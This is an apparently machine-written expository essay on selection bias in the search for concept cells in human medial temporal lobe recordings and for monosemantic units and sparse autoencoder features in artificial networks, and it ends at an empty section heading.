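# Selection bias in the search for concept-specific neurons, in brains and in neural networks

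## Concept cells and monosemantic units, and how researchers look for them

Neuroscientists who record from the human brain sometimes find a cell that responds to pictures of one person or object and to almost nothing else they show. They call it a concept cell. Researchers who study artificial neural networks look for a counterpart, a component that responds to one coherent concept, and call it monosemantic. Both groups work from a sample: they examine only some cells or components, show a small part of all possible inputs, and use a rule they chose themselves to decide which cells or components qualify. Selection bias is the error that results when such a sample differs from the whole in a way that affects the result.

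Suppose a cell responds to 1 picture out of 100, and most of the other cells under study respond to none. The patient knows thousands of other people and things. To calculate how much we can conclude about the untested pictures and the silent cells, let a be the share of all possible pictures that make a cell respond. If the experimenter draws 100 pictures at random, the chance that the cell responds to none is (1 − a)^100, and the chance that it responds to exactly one is 100a(1 − a)^99. For a patient who knows 10,000 things, the results are as follows.

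| Things the cell responds to, out of 10,000 | Chance of no response to 100 pictures | Chance of exactly one response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 400 | 2% | 7% |

A cell that responds to 10 things is about as likely to produce a single response as a cell that responds to 400. A cell that produces no response may respond to nothing, or the set may not have included the one picture it responds to. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, note that testing one cell directly would require pictures covering a large part of everything the patient knows, which is far beyond current experiments.

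### Grandmother cells and concept cells

The idea that one cell might represent one object predates recordings of such cells. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces it to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who predicted in 1967 that single neurons, which he called gnostic neurons, would respond to faces, hands, places and other complex things. He based this partly on the discovery that cells in the visual system become more selective at each stage of processing, and partly on patients who lose the ability to recognise one category of thing after brain damage.

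The name "grandmother cell" comes from a made-up story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she appears, and removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy can no longer think of his mother, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. In 1972 Horace Barlow argued that no single cell could carry all the aspects of what a person sees, and proposed a small group of "cardinal" cells for each percept.

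A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell whose strong firing signals only one particular person, object or memory. Many such cells may represent the same grandmother, as in Lettvin's story. In the opposite scheme, population coding, only the pattern across many cells identifies the grandmother. One cell might respond to wrinkles, another to white hair and another to several old women. Gross's laboratory reported cells in monkeys that fire selectively to faces. Even the most selective of these usually also fire, more weakly, to a variety of other faces, so they do not meet the strict definition.

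Researchers measure two properties, selectivity and invariance, to judge how close a real cell comes to an ideal concept cell. A cell is selective if it responds to few of the inputs, and invariant if it keeps responding when the same person appears in another pose, in other clothes, or only as a written name. A cell that fires to one photograph of an actress but to no other photographs of her is selective but not invariant.

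Researchers usually measure a cell's selectivity by its response fraction, the share of distinct inputs that make it respond above a set threshold. Neuroscience papers call this sparsity or sparseness, which can be confusing because a "sparser" cell has a lower value. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) gives two reference points. If a brain stores U different things, a grandmother cell has a response fraction of 1/U, while each cell in a fully distributed code responds to about half of those things.

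### The 2005 recordings

The best-known evidence comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), which studied eight patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, so clinical need determined which cells the researchers could reach. Fine wires at the electrode tips recorded from the hippocampus and three neighbouring areas of the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory.

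A wire of this kind picks up electrical spikes from several cells at once. Researchers group the spikes by shape, which is called spike sorting, and each group is a recorded unit. A group that seems to come from one cell is a single unit, and a group that mixes several cells is a multi-unit. Without sorting, researchers can miss a selective cell. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe a 16-minute recording with 17,439 spikes, of which 204 belonged to a unit that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal. The response was invisible in the unsorted signal.

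Quian Quiroga and colleagues began with a screening session, in which they showed each patient an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, plus pictures chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second, in shuffled order. To stay attentive, patients pressed a key to indicate whether the picture contained a human face. The team quickly analysed the data and built a testing session from the pictures that had produced responses. For each person or object that had driven at least one unit, patients saw three to eight different views. If too few pictures had produced a clear response, the team used those with the strongest responses. A testing session had 89 pictures on average, showing about 14 people or things. It followed the screening as soon as possible, because the wires can stop picking up a cell within hours.

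A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median spike count between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded the average background by five standard deviations. Of 993 recorded units (343 single units and 650 multi-units), 132 responded to at least one picture. These units responded to an average of 2.8 percent of the pictures in the testing sessions; the average in the screening sessions was 3.1 percent.

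The team then tested the 132 responsive units for invariance. One of these units became famous for responding to the actress Jennifer Aniston. The patient saw 87 pictures, seven of them showing Aniston alone. The researchers set a very high threshold for a response and lowered it step by step. At each step they recorded the hit rate (the share of Aniston pictures above the threshold) and the false-alarm rate (the share of all other pictures above it). They plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 if every Aniston picture drew a stronger response than every other picture, and about 0.5 if the unit doesn't distinguish between them. This unit scored 1.00. To count as invariant, a unit had to beat the scores of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures.

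Fifty-one of the 132 units passed. Thirty-eight responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to kinds of food. Forty-three of the 51 responded to one person or thing and eight to two. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to Berry dressed as Catwoman and to her written name. Only eight of the 132 units responded to a name in this way. One multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House.

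Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, took 51 to be the number of units that responded to a single picture in the screening session. Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported no such count. Their 51 units are those that passed the invariance test, which used data from the testing sessions. This difference affects any later calculation that starts from "51 units with one response".

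Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found "single neurons coding uniquely for discrete percepts", and gave three reasons. Some units responded to more than one person. The sessions covered a tiny part of what the patients could have seen. And if each cell responded to only one person, half an hour of pictures would hardly ever include that person, so the success of the search suggests that each cell responds to more. The Aniston unit, for example, also responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

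The third reason is weaker for a large sample than for a single cell. If each of 993 units responded to exactly one thing out of 10,000, about nine would respond to one of 94 pictures drawn at random. That is far fewer than the 132 that did respond, but the example shows that the answer depends on the 861 units that responded to none of the pictures. Other researchers have since used the recordings to estimate how many things a typical cell responds to, and they disagree.

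Researchers still use the two-session design. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* (2024) describes 21 patients who first did a screening task, which identified images that highly selective cells responded to, and then a memory task built from those images.

### Units in an artificial network

Each neuron in an artificial network has an activation, a number computed from the network's input that is analogous to a brain cell's firing rate. Some of these neurons are monosemantic, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and another in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.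 One suggested cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over a combination of neurons (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*).

If that is right, single neurons are the wrong place to look, and researchers need a way to recover the combinations. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a large set. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, set out the usual form. Let x be the list of activations at one layer of the model. The autoencoder computes a much longer list of features

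f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where W_enc and b_enc are learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. It then rebuilds the original activations from the features as W_dec f + b_dec. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the use of many features at once, so that typically fewer than 1 percent of them are active for any input. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Current autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144.

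The penalty encourages each feature to stand for one concept but does not guarantee it. Kim and colleagues describe features that respond to texts with no common pattern, and pairs of features that split one concept between them in no sensible way. The term "network unit" covers both neurons and features, because researchers use much the same two methods to search both for concepts.

One way to search is to start with a unit, run a large collection of texts or images through the model, and examine those that activate the unit most strongly. A unit whose top examples contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets the label "mathematics", and one whose top examples contain "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets the label "spelling mistakes". Nobody can do this by hand for 262,144 features. Kim and colleagues note that researchers typically inspect around a hundred and leave the rest to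 language models, which write the labels and grade them.

A unit's top-activating examples show what it responds to most strongly, but not how often it stays inactive when the concept is present or what produces its weaker activations. Some autoencoder features appear to track a concept but fail to activate on arbitrary examples of it, where a different feature activates instead. These exceptions don't show up among the top-activating examples, so finding them requires collecting many examples of the concept and counting how many activate the feature.

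The other common procedure starts from the concept. The researcher collects inputs that contain it and inputs that do not, scores every unit in the model on how well its activation separates the two groups, and keeps the highest-scoring units. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) did this for five personality traits, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as its main model. The inputs were the 60 short statements of a standard questionnaire, 12 for each trait. For each unit, Harada and Hamada sorted the statements by activation and computed the average precision. This measure takes, at each statement about the trait, the share of statements up to and including that one that are about the trait, and then averages those shares. If there were three such statements, at places 1, 2 and 4, the shares would be 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision would be 0.92. A unit that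 puts all 12 statements about extraversion ahead of the other 48 scores 1.

The score has no natural cut-off, so the researcher must choose one. Harada and Hamada took the top 1,000 units per trait to map where in the model they lie, the top 10 percent to see how far the sets for different traits overlap, and the top 30 percent to test the effect of changing the units' activations. Those changes often shifted the model's internal representation towards the intended trait, but shifted its answers less reliably.

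Other studies rank units by a correlation, the difference between two averages or a statistical test for each unit, and the choice of score limits what the search can find. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked units by linear correlation with the size of a number and found only units whose activation rises or falls steadily. A score that allowed for curves revealed units that peak at a middle number, which made up as much as 43 percent of the selected units in some models.

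A good score is also weak evidence of what a unit does in the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example, picked after the fact, in which a model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

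### Missed cells and inflated selectivity

Two errors can bias these searches in opposite directions. One is missed-cell bias, the undercounting of highly selective cells because none of the inputs shown drives them. For example, if a cell responds only to the patient's first schoolteacher, and the screening set includes the Tower of Pisa and a few dozen celebrities but not the teacher, the cell is counted among the 861 units without a response. A less selective cell that responds to 4 percent of all pictures will almost certainly respond to at least one of 100 shown, so it enters the published sample. Magyar and Collins call the reported responsive cells an "extremely biased sample" for this reason.

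Inflation is the error of overstating a unit's selectivity because it was picked for looking selective. Imagine a network whose units respond to the 60 questionnaire statements purely at random. The chance that a given unit's five strongest statements all concern extraversion is about 1 in 6,900. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examined language models with between 40,000 and 2 million neurons. Among 400,000 random units, about 58 would have only extraversion statements in their top five, and anyone who read those statements could reasonably label each unit an extraversion neuron. With a fresh set of statements, the share about extraversion in these units' top fives would fall to about one in five.

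## The view that human recordings show sparse but shared coding

Waydo and colleagues, who included three of the 2005 study's five authors, used the 861 units that did not respond in the 2005 recordings, as well as those that did, to estimate how many things a typical cell responds to. They estimated that a typical cell responds to 50 to 150 of the things a person knows, and that several million cells respond to each thing. On this view, the code is sparse because a typical cell does not respond to about 99 percent of what the person knows, and shared because each cell helps to represent many different things.

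### From a count of responses to a response fraction

The method first classifies each cell as responding or not responding to each picture. Waydo and colleagues applied the 2005 criterion for a response, at thresholds of three and five standard deviations. This classification discards information about how strongly the cell fired, but measures that keep it can be very misleading for cells that seldom fire. One common measure divides the square of a cell's average firing rate by the average of its squared rates. Waydo (2008), in *Explicit Object Representation by Sparse Neural Codes*, gives the example of a cell that fires at 5 spikes per second to 5 percent of pictures and is otherwise silent. It scores 5 percent. Adding a constant background of one spike per second raises the score to 57 percent, although the cell still responds to the same pictures. On the human recordings, this measure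 averaged 37.8 percent, while the share of pictures with responses above three standard deviations averaged 1.5 percent.

Later recordings support the yes-or-no simplification. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed each picture or name 30 times, compared with six times in earlier studies. Most pictures and names produced either a response close to the cell's maximum or no response above background.

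Let a again be the response fraction, and suppose that a cell responds to s of S pictures. If the responses to different pictures are independent, the probability of this result is

P(s | a) = C(S, s) a^s (1 − a)^(S − s),

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. This formula gives the probability of the data when a is known. The researchers had the data and wanted a, so they used Bayes' rule, which multiplies the formula by a prior (how likely each value of a was before the experiment) and divides by the overall probability of the data. They chose a flat prior, in which every value of a between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Every count from 0 to S then has the same overall probability, 1/(S + 1), and the result is

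f(a | s) = (S + 1) C(S, s) a^s (1 − a)^(S − s).

The 2006 paper prints this formula and the one for many cells in each other's places; Waydo's thesis has them in the right order.

For a cell that responds to 1 picture in 100, the formula becomes 10,100 a(1 − a)^99. This curve peaks at 1 percent and has a mean of 2 percent, with 95 percent of the probability between 0.24 and 5.4 percent. If the patient knows 10,000 things, the cell could respond to between 24 and 540 of them.

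Even that wide range depends on the prior. A flat prior gives response fractions below 0.1 percent a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, so it treats extremely selective cells as very unlikely. A single cell provides too little data to overcome this. If a cell responds to none of 100 pictures, the average estimate of its response fraction is still about 1 percent.

### Why recording many cells together helps

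If 30 cells all see the same 100 pictures and none ever responds, analysing each cell separately gives an estimate that it responds to about 1 percent of pictures. But if that were right for every cell, we would expect about 30 responses in total, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a trillion. The true fraction must be much lower, but only analysing the cells together shows this.

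Waydo and colleagues therefore treated each recording session as one experiment. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, or about 3,700 unit-picture pairs. The uncertainty of an estimated proportion shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tests, so 42 times as many tests make the estimate about six times as precise. The flat prior also has less influence.

From each session the team took two numbers: n, the number of units that responded to at least one picture, and s, which now stands for the number of pictures that drove at least one unit. With N units and S pictures, the probability of this pair of numbers is

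P(n, s | a) = C(S, s) C(N, n) (1 − a)^(NS) Σ (−1)^(n−k) C(n, k) [(1 − a)^(−k) − 1]^s,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n. The two factors at the front count the ways to choose the pictures and the units. The sum adds up all the patterns in which every chosen unit responds at least once and every chosen picture drives at least one unit. Bayes' rule with the same flat prior then gives one curve for a per session.

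The gain in precision requires that the units respond independently and that they all share one response fraction. The team found no significant correlations between units, which supports independence, but had no comparable evidence for a shared fraction.

### The estimate of 50 to 150 things

The data came from 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. At a threshold of five standard deviations, the probability curves for *a* from single sessions peaked between 0.16 and 1.64 percent. The average of the 34 curves peaked at 0.23 percent and had a mean of 0.54 percent, with 95 percent of the probability below 1.4 percent. At a threshold of three standard deviations, the average curve peaked at 0.70 percent and had a mean of 1.2 percent. Waydo and colleagues concluded that the value of *a* most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 percent.

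These values include units that never responded, so they are lower than the 2.8 percent that Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005, which is an average over responsive units only.

The team used a 1987 estimate that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects. If a neuron responds to 0.54 percent of them, it responds to between 54 and 162 objects, which the team rounded to 50 and 150. The same percentage of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe gives about 5 million active cells for each object. Both figures are averages. If a few cells responded to thousands of objects and the rest to a handful, the average could still be 50 to 150, although hardly any cell would respond to that many.

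The recordings contain a sign of such unevenness. If every cell had a response fraction of 0.54 percent, an average session should have had 15.9 responsive units, but it had about half that, 7.9. An average of 16.4 pictures drove at least one unit, which is much closer to the predicted 17.9. The response fraction estimated from the number of responsive units is about 0.24 percent, while the estimate from the number of pictures is about 0.49 percent.

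Waydo and colleagues nevertheless judged that the model agreed very well with the data. They cited the share of pictures that drove two or more units at once, which was 4.1 percent against a predicted 2.2 percent, and noted that sessions differed in their numbers of units and pictures. Those differences are unlikely to explain a count that is half the predicted one. Such a count would easily arise if cells differed in their response fractions, as the two-population model of Magyar and Collins allows.

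### Biases in both directions

Waydo and colleagues assumed that every recorded unit helps to represent objects. Some may have a different function, and counting those as very selective object cells makes the estimate too low. When the team dropped half of the unresponsive units and repeated the analysis, the mean estimate rose from 0.54 to 0.9 percent at the higher threshold and from 1.2 to 1.8 percent at the lower one. They called this bias small, but at the higher threshold, correcting for it adds two thirds to the estimated number of things each cell responds to.

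| Analysis | Response fraction | Things per cell, out of 10,000 | Things per cell, out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five standard deviations, peak | 0.23% | 23 | 69 |
| Five standard deviations, mean | 0.54% | 54 | 162 |
| Same, half of unresponsive units dropped | 0.9% | 90 | 270 |
| Three standard deviations, mean | 1.2% | 120 | 360 |
| Same, half of unresponsive units dropped | 1.8% | 180 | 540 |

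Two other biases make the estimate too high. Electrodes miss many silent cells, which may be more selective than the cells they pick up. The researchers also chose pictures of things the patients knew well, such as celebrities, landmarks and relatives, and these may produce more responses than less familiar things. Suppose a cell responds to 0.54 percent of the 1,000 things a patient knows best and to 0.1 percent of the other 9,000. It would respond to about 14 things, but applying the rate for the best-known things to all 10,000 would give 54. Waydo and colleagues therefore described their result as an upper bound. It is one only if these two biases outweigh the downward one, and the team did not measure either of the two.

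The number of things each cell responds to also depends on what the cells do. Some cells in the hippocampus respond to whether a picture is new or familiar. If the recorded cells represent recently seen things, the relevant total might be a few hundred, and a cell that responds to the same fraction of them would respond to only one or a few.

### Cells that respond to related things

Quian Quiroga and his colleagues have since added an argument based on which things activate the same cell. These things often have a personal or historical connection, like the two *Friends* actresses who activated the same cell. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a cell that responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both appeared in *Rocky* films. It did not respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky, so its responses do not fit the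 category "characters from *Rocky*". Another cell responded to pictures of an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*.

These links can form quickly. When researchers repeatedly pair a picture that drives a cell with one that does not, the cell can begin to respond to both. Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that the brain stores memories of events in this way, with some of the cells that respond to one person also beginning to respond to another person met on the same occasion. Strict grandmother cells could not store memories this way, because each would respond to only one person.

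Rey and colleagues report that a cell that responds to one person has about a 4 percent chance of responding to a second person closely associated with the first, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton, and less than a 1 percent chance of responding to an unrelated person. In their own recordings, 7 of 35 responsive units responded to more than one person. The team chose the three to five pictures for each session because they had already triggered responses in a screening test, so this fraction is not a rate for cells in general. But it shows that some cells respond to more than one person even when very few people are tested.

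Shared cells can still identify a person if the brain combines the activity of several. Suppose someone knows 10,000 things, and each cell responds to an independently chosen 0.54 percent of them. When one cell fires, about 54 things could be the cause. When two particular cells fire together, an average of only 0.3 other things would also activate both. Associated people share more cells than this calculation assumes, so telling them apart would take somewhat more cells.

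### The dispute with Bowers

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended grandmother cells in 2009. *Grandmother cells* (Thomas and French, 2016) summarises his position as the claim that activity in any one of the cells representing a grandmother is enough to tell that she has entered the room. By the estimate of Waydo and colleagues, a typical cell fails this test, because dozens of different stimuli could have caused it to fire.

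Bowers objected that failures to find grandmother cells often come from tests with unfamiliar items. A person with grandmother cells would have them only for things they already know. A stranger's face would have no cell of its own and might weakly activate the cells for several similar-looking acquaintances. A researcher who showed only strangers' faces would record broad, overlapping responses and could wrongly conclude that no cell is specific to one person. This problem could affect some animal studies, such as the macaque recordings described in Waydo's thesis. Those recordings, from the temporal cortex, used 23 faces and 45 other pictures and gave an average response fraction of 33 percent. If the monkeys did not know the faces, the result is weak evidence about how their brains represent faces they do know.

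The objection is much weaker against the human recordings, in which patients saw people and places they knew and some cells still responded to two or more of them. A defender of grandmother cells could reply that a cell responding to both Aniston and Kudrow represents one thing, their television series. That reply is harder to defend for the *Rocky* cell, which did not respond to the main character.

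Part of the disagreement is about words. Thomas and French describe a 2010 exchange between Bowers and his critics as a dispute over how sparse a code must be to count as one cell for one thing. *Commentary: The Value of Failure in Science* (2020) argues that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same, because researchers define both as responding to one meaning across pictures, names and voices. It replies to Barwich's *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), which argued that plausibility alone is too weak a reason to keep the idea of grandmother cells. The commentary's definition doesn't require that the cell respond to nothing else, and the human recordings cast doubt on whether cells are that selective.

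Thomas and French accept that grandmother cells may exist but doubt that they contribute to recognition. Their main evidence comes from 219 neurons in the temporal cortex of a monkey that was sorting pictures into trees and other things. A computer classifier identified the category of each picture from the neurons' activity with 83 percent accuracy. Removing the 57 neurons that responded to only one category did not significantly change the classifier's accuracy, while removing 49 neurons that responded more broadly made it much worse. This shows where a classifier can find information about a broad category, but not which neurons the monkey's brain uses or how the monkey recognises one familiar individual.

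They also point out that brain damage can destroy the ability to recognise faces or living things, but they know of no patient who lost the ability to recognise just one person. Such patients would be very unlikely under either view, because neighbouring cells in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things. If millions of cells represent each person, no injury could destroy the cells for one person and spare those for everyone else.

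### Recordings with larger picture sets

Several recent studies showed patients 500 pictures, about five times as many as in 2005. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 874 cells in 15 patients responded to photographs from ImageNet, a public image collection. Of these cells, 121 responded selectively to at least one category of object: 39 to a single category and 82 to several, with an average of 5.4 categories each. Just over half of the 82 responded to categories that look alike. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found cells that respond to groups of objects related in appearance and meaning, and still described the code as sparse.

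The results from 2025 imply that an average cell responds to about 1.1 percent of the categories, counting cells with no selective response. This is close to the 1.2 percent that Waydo and colleagues found at their lower threshold, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Cao, Brunner and colleagues required a response of only 1.5 standard deviations above background. About 44 of 874 unselective cells would also pass their initial statistical test, though the threshold would then remove some of them. Arruda and Quian Quiroga criticised a related study of faces for similar leniency, saying that its threshold of two standard deviations and single presentation of each picture could have produced many false responses.

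The larger sets also cover fewer kinds of things than their size suggests. The 500 ImageNet pictures show 50 categories, with ten pictures of each, whereas the sessions that Waydo and colleagues analysed had 88 pictures on average. A cell that responds to 10 out of 10,000 kinds of things has a 95 percent chance of responding to none of 50 kinds drawn at random. Because the ImageNet photographs show generic dogs and chairs rather than the patient's own, Bowers's objection about unfamiliar items applies to them more than to the 2005 pictures. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* (2026) reports on 1,770 neurons, also with sets of 500 pictures, but one of its two sets covers only ten categories.

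*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep reflects* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like much stronger selectivity. Of 1,415 units, 339 responded to at least one picture, and 314 of those responded to exactly one. But each patient saw at most 12 pictures in this part of the study, chosen from a screening set of 100 to 150 because they had already produced responses. A cell that responds to 1 percent of all things, and to one of the 12 pictures, has about a 90 percent chance of responding to none of the other 11. The study therefore cannot distinguish a cell that responds to one thing from a cell that responds to a hundred. Missed-cell bias also applies, as Niediek and colleagues acknowledge for their unresponsive units.

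None of these studies improves on the 2006 estimate. Rey and colleagues were still citing it in 2020 when they wrote that a familiar concept activates about 0.2 percent of the neurons. The newer work may miss more of the most selective cells. Cao, Brunner and colleagues recorded 1,204 neurons in 2025 but excluded the 330 that fired less than about once every seven seconds, and cells that respond to very few stimuli are likely to be among those excluded.

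## The view that recordings miss most highly selective cells

Physicists reached a different conclusion from the same kind of recordings in two analyses, Collins and Jin (2006) and Magyar and Collins (2014). They argue that more than nine in ten cells in the hippocampus respond to about one picture in a thousand or fewer, while the remaining few percent respond to several pictures in a typical session. Published counts of responsive cells nearly always include those few percent but seldom include the rest. If so, very few cells respond at a rate close to a single average such as the 0.54 percent of Waydo and colleagues.

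The argument covers recorded units that responded to no picture, such as 861 of the 993 units in the 2005 study, and cells that lay close to an electrode but never appeared in the data. Researchers can count the unresponsive units but can only estimate how many cells their electrodes missed.

### How cells drop out of recordings

An electrode outside a cell detects the cell only when it fires. For decades, researchers slowly pushed a metal electrode through an animal's brain until they found spikes, then recorded there. This favours fast-firing cells, as *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* points out.

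Collins and Jin quote a 1989 study of the rat hippocampus by Thompson and Best, who advanced their electrodes until they had isolated at least one cell. They used an anaesthetic that makes these cells more active, but still had to leave out any cell that gave no detectable spikes. Nearly two thirds of the main excitatory cells they isolated fell silent once the rats were awake and moving. The silent cells fired again when the researchers anaesthetised the rats again, so the electrode had not killed them.

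Researchers making human recordings don't search for active cells in this way. But spike sorting still misses cells that seldom fire, because the software needs tens of spikes to form a group, according to *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns*. A cell that fired four spikes whenever the patient saw one particular landmark, and was otherwise silent, would produce 24 spikes over six showings, which may or may not be enough. If the landmark were not in the set, the cell would produce no spikes and go undetected.

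Researchers have also often published results only for the cells that responded, a practice Olshausen and Field criticised in 2005. The 2005 human study did report how many units were unresponsive, and both Waydo and colleagues and the physicists needed that number for their estimates.

Recordings seem to miss a large number of cells. In 2000, Henze and colleagues recorded rat hippocampal cells from inside and outside at the same time, and the outside electrode could detect cells up to about 50 micrometres away. A sphere of that radius contains about a hundred neurons, but researchers usually identify fewer than ten per recording channel (*Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* reviews the discrepancy). Waydo and colleagues cited a figure of 120 to 140 neurons within range of a tetrode, a bundle of four wires, but reported 1 to 5 units per electrode in their own recordings.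 In 2006, Shoham, O'Connor and Segev compared the missing neurons to dark matter in astronomy.

Missing cells support the physicists' view only if they are silent because none of the stimuli shown makes them fire. Some evidence suggests this is the case. A researcher can place a fine electrode against a single cell and inject current to make it fire, which confirms that the cell is there and working. With this method, *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* found that 163 of 190 recordings in one layer of the rat hippocampus came from neurons that stayed silent while the animal explored. Another argument, which *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility Studies of Neural Implants* calls the "quiet brain" hypothesis, is that the brain already uses 20 percent of the oxygen a person takes in and does not have the energy for more than occasional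 spiking by a small share of its neurons.

Recordings can also miss cells for reasons unrelated to selectivity. The electrode may damage tissue as it enters, or the probe may block the signal on one side. Optical methods find about 50 percent of neurons active where electrodes find less than 10 percent, which suggests that electrodes miss some cells that fire. The expected number of cells also depends heavily on the detection distance, because doubling the distance multiplies the volume by eight. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* found large spikes only within 48 micrometres, though other groups have reported detecting cells more than 100 micrometres away. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Sometimes extracellular recordings fail for good reasons*, proved that an isolated cell whose membrane has the same properties everywhere produces no extracellular signal when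 it fires. Their proof concerns an idealised cell, so it shows that such hidden firing is possible, but not that it is common in the hippocampus.

A few researchers go further and think that most neurons never fire at all. Neuroskeptic (2019), in *Silent Neurons*, doubts this because a neuron that is silent in one experiment might respond if the animal encountered a wider variety of things. This objection is a form of the argument that recordings miss highly selective cells.

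### Counting responses with a mixture of populations

The correction starts from a simple count: how many cells responded to no picture, to one, to two, and so on. For a cell with response fraction a, the probability of k responses to S pictures is the same binomial formula as before, C(S, k) a^k (1 − a)^(S − k). Collins and Jin then let cells differ. If a share f₁ of the cells has response fraction a₁, a share f₂ has a₂, and so on, a randomly chosen cell gives k responses with probability

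P(k) = Σ fᵢ C(S, k) aᵢ^k (1 − aᵢ)^(S − k),

where the sum runs over the populations. Multiplying by the number of cells gives the expected count. If response fractions vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. The formula requires that the cells and pictures be random samples of some larger class. Unlike the formula of Waydo and colleagues, it holds on average even if the cells' responses are correlated.

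Pooling many cells makes even very small response fractions measurable. If a thousand cells each respond to one in a thousand pictures, and each is tested with 97 pictures, they should produce about 97 responses in total.

The 2005 results alone rule out a single population. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one of about 94 screening pictures. If all units shared one response fraction, it would have to be about 0.15 percent to produce that many responsive units. The average responsive unit would then respond to 1.07 pictures, but the measured average was 2.9. A higher shared fraction would produce more multiple responses but also far too many responsive units, as it did in the sessions that Waydo and colleagues analysed.

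### The 2006 fit and its 100,000 categories

To fit two populations, Collins and Jin first converted units to cells, counting each of the 650 multi-units as 2.5 cells on average. With the 343 single units, this gives about 2,000 cells. Of the 132 responsive cells, they assumed that 51 responded to one picture and 81 to two or more. Since the 132 cells averaged 2.9 responses, the 81 must have averaged (2.9 × 132 − 51)/81 = 4.1.

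Cells that respond to a thousandth of the pictures almost never respond twice in one session, so the 81 cells should nearly all belong to the less selective population. If a cell in this population responds to m pictures on average, those of its members with at least two responses average

m(1 − e^(−m)) / (1 − (1 + m)e^(−m)).

This equals 4.1 when m is 3.7, which is 4 percent of 93.9 pictures. The population then makes up 4.6 percent of the 2,000 cells. About eight of its cells should have responded just once, but 51 cells in the recordings did. The other 43 responses must come from the remaining 1,900 or so cells, which on average would each respond to one picture in 4,200, or 0.024 percent.

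At one point the paper gives the less selective population's share as 0.95, which should be about 0.05. With 95 percent of cells at 4 percent, about 1,850 of the 2,000 cells would have responded.

The figure of 51 comes from the misreading described in the first section, but the error has only a modest effect on the result. In the fuller data that Magyar and Collins used, 232 of 412 responsive units responded to exactly one picture. If the same proportion held in 2005, about 74 units responded to exactly one picture, and the calculation gives one response per 2,500 pictures instead of 4,200.

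Next, Collins and Jin corrected for cells that the electrodes missed. They assumed 130 cells within range of each electrode and two identified units, or 65 cells per unit. Each unit already contained about two cells, so they put the true number of cells at about 30 times the number detected, a factor they called K. With K at 30, 60,000 cells were within range instead of 2,000, and the same 43 responses mean that each cell responded to an average of one picture in 130,000. The share of less selective cells falls from 4.6 to 0.15 percent (the paper prints 0.015), but their response fraction stays at 4 percent, because such cells nearly always respond to something and get counted.

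Collins and Jin concluded that the highly selective cells could represent 100,000 categories or more, enough for each cell to represent a single person or memory. They judged the number accurate to within a factor of about two. That is optimistic, because nearly all of K depends on the assumption that undetected cells are healthy, silent and as selective as the rest. If damage, distance or weak signals explain why half of them went undetected, the estimate falls by half.

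### Why grandmother cells would come with less selective ones

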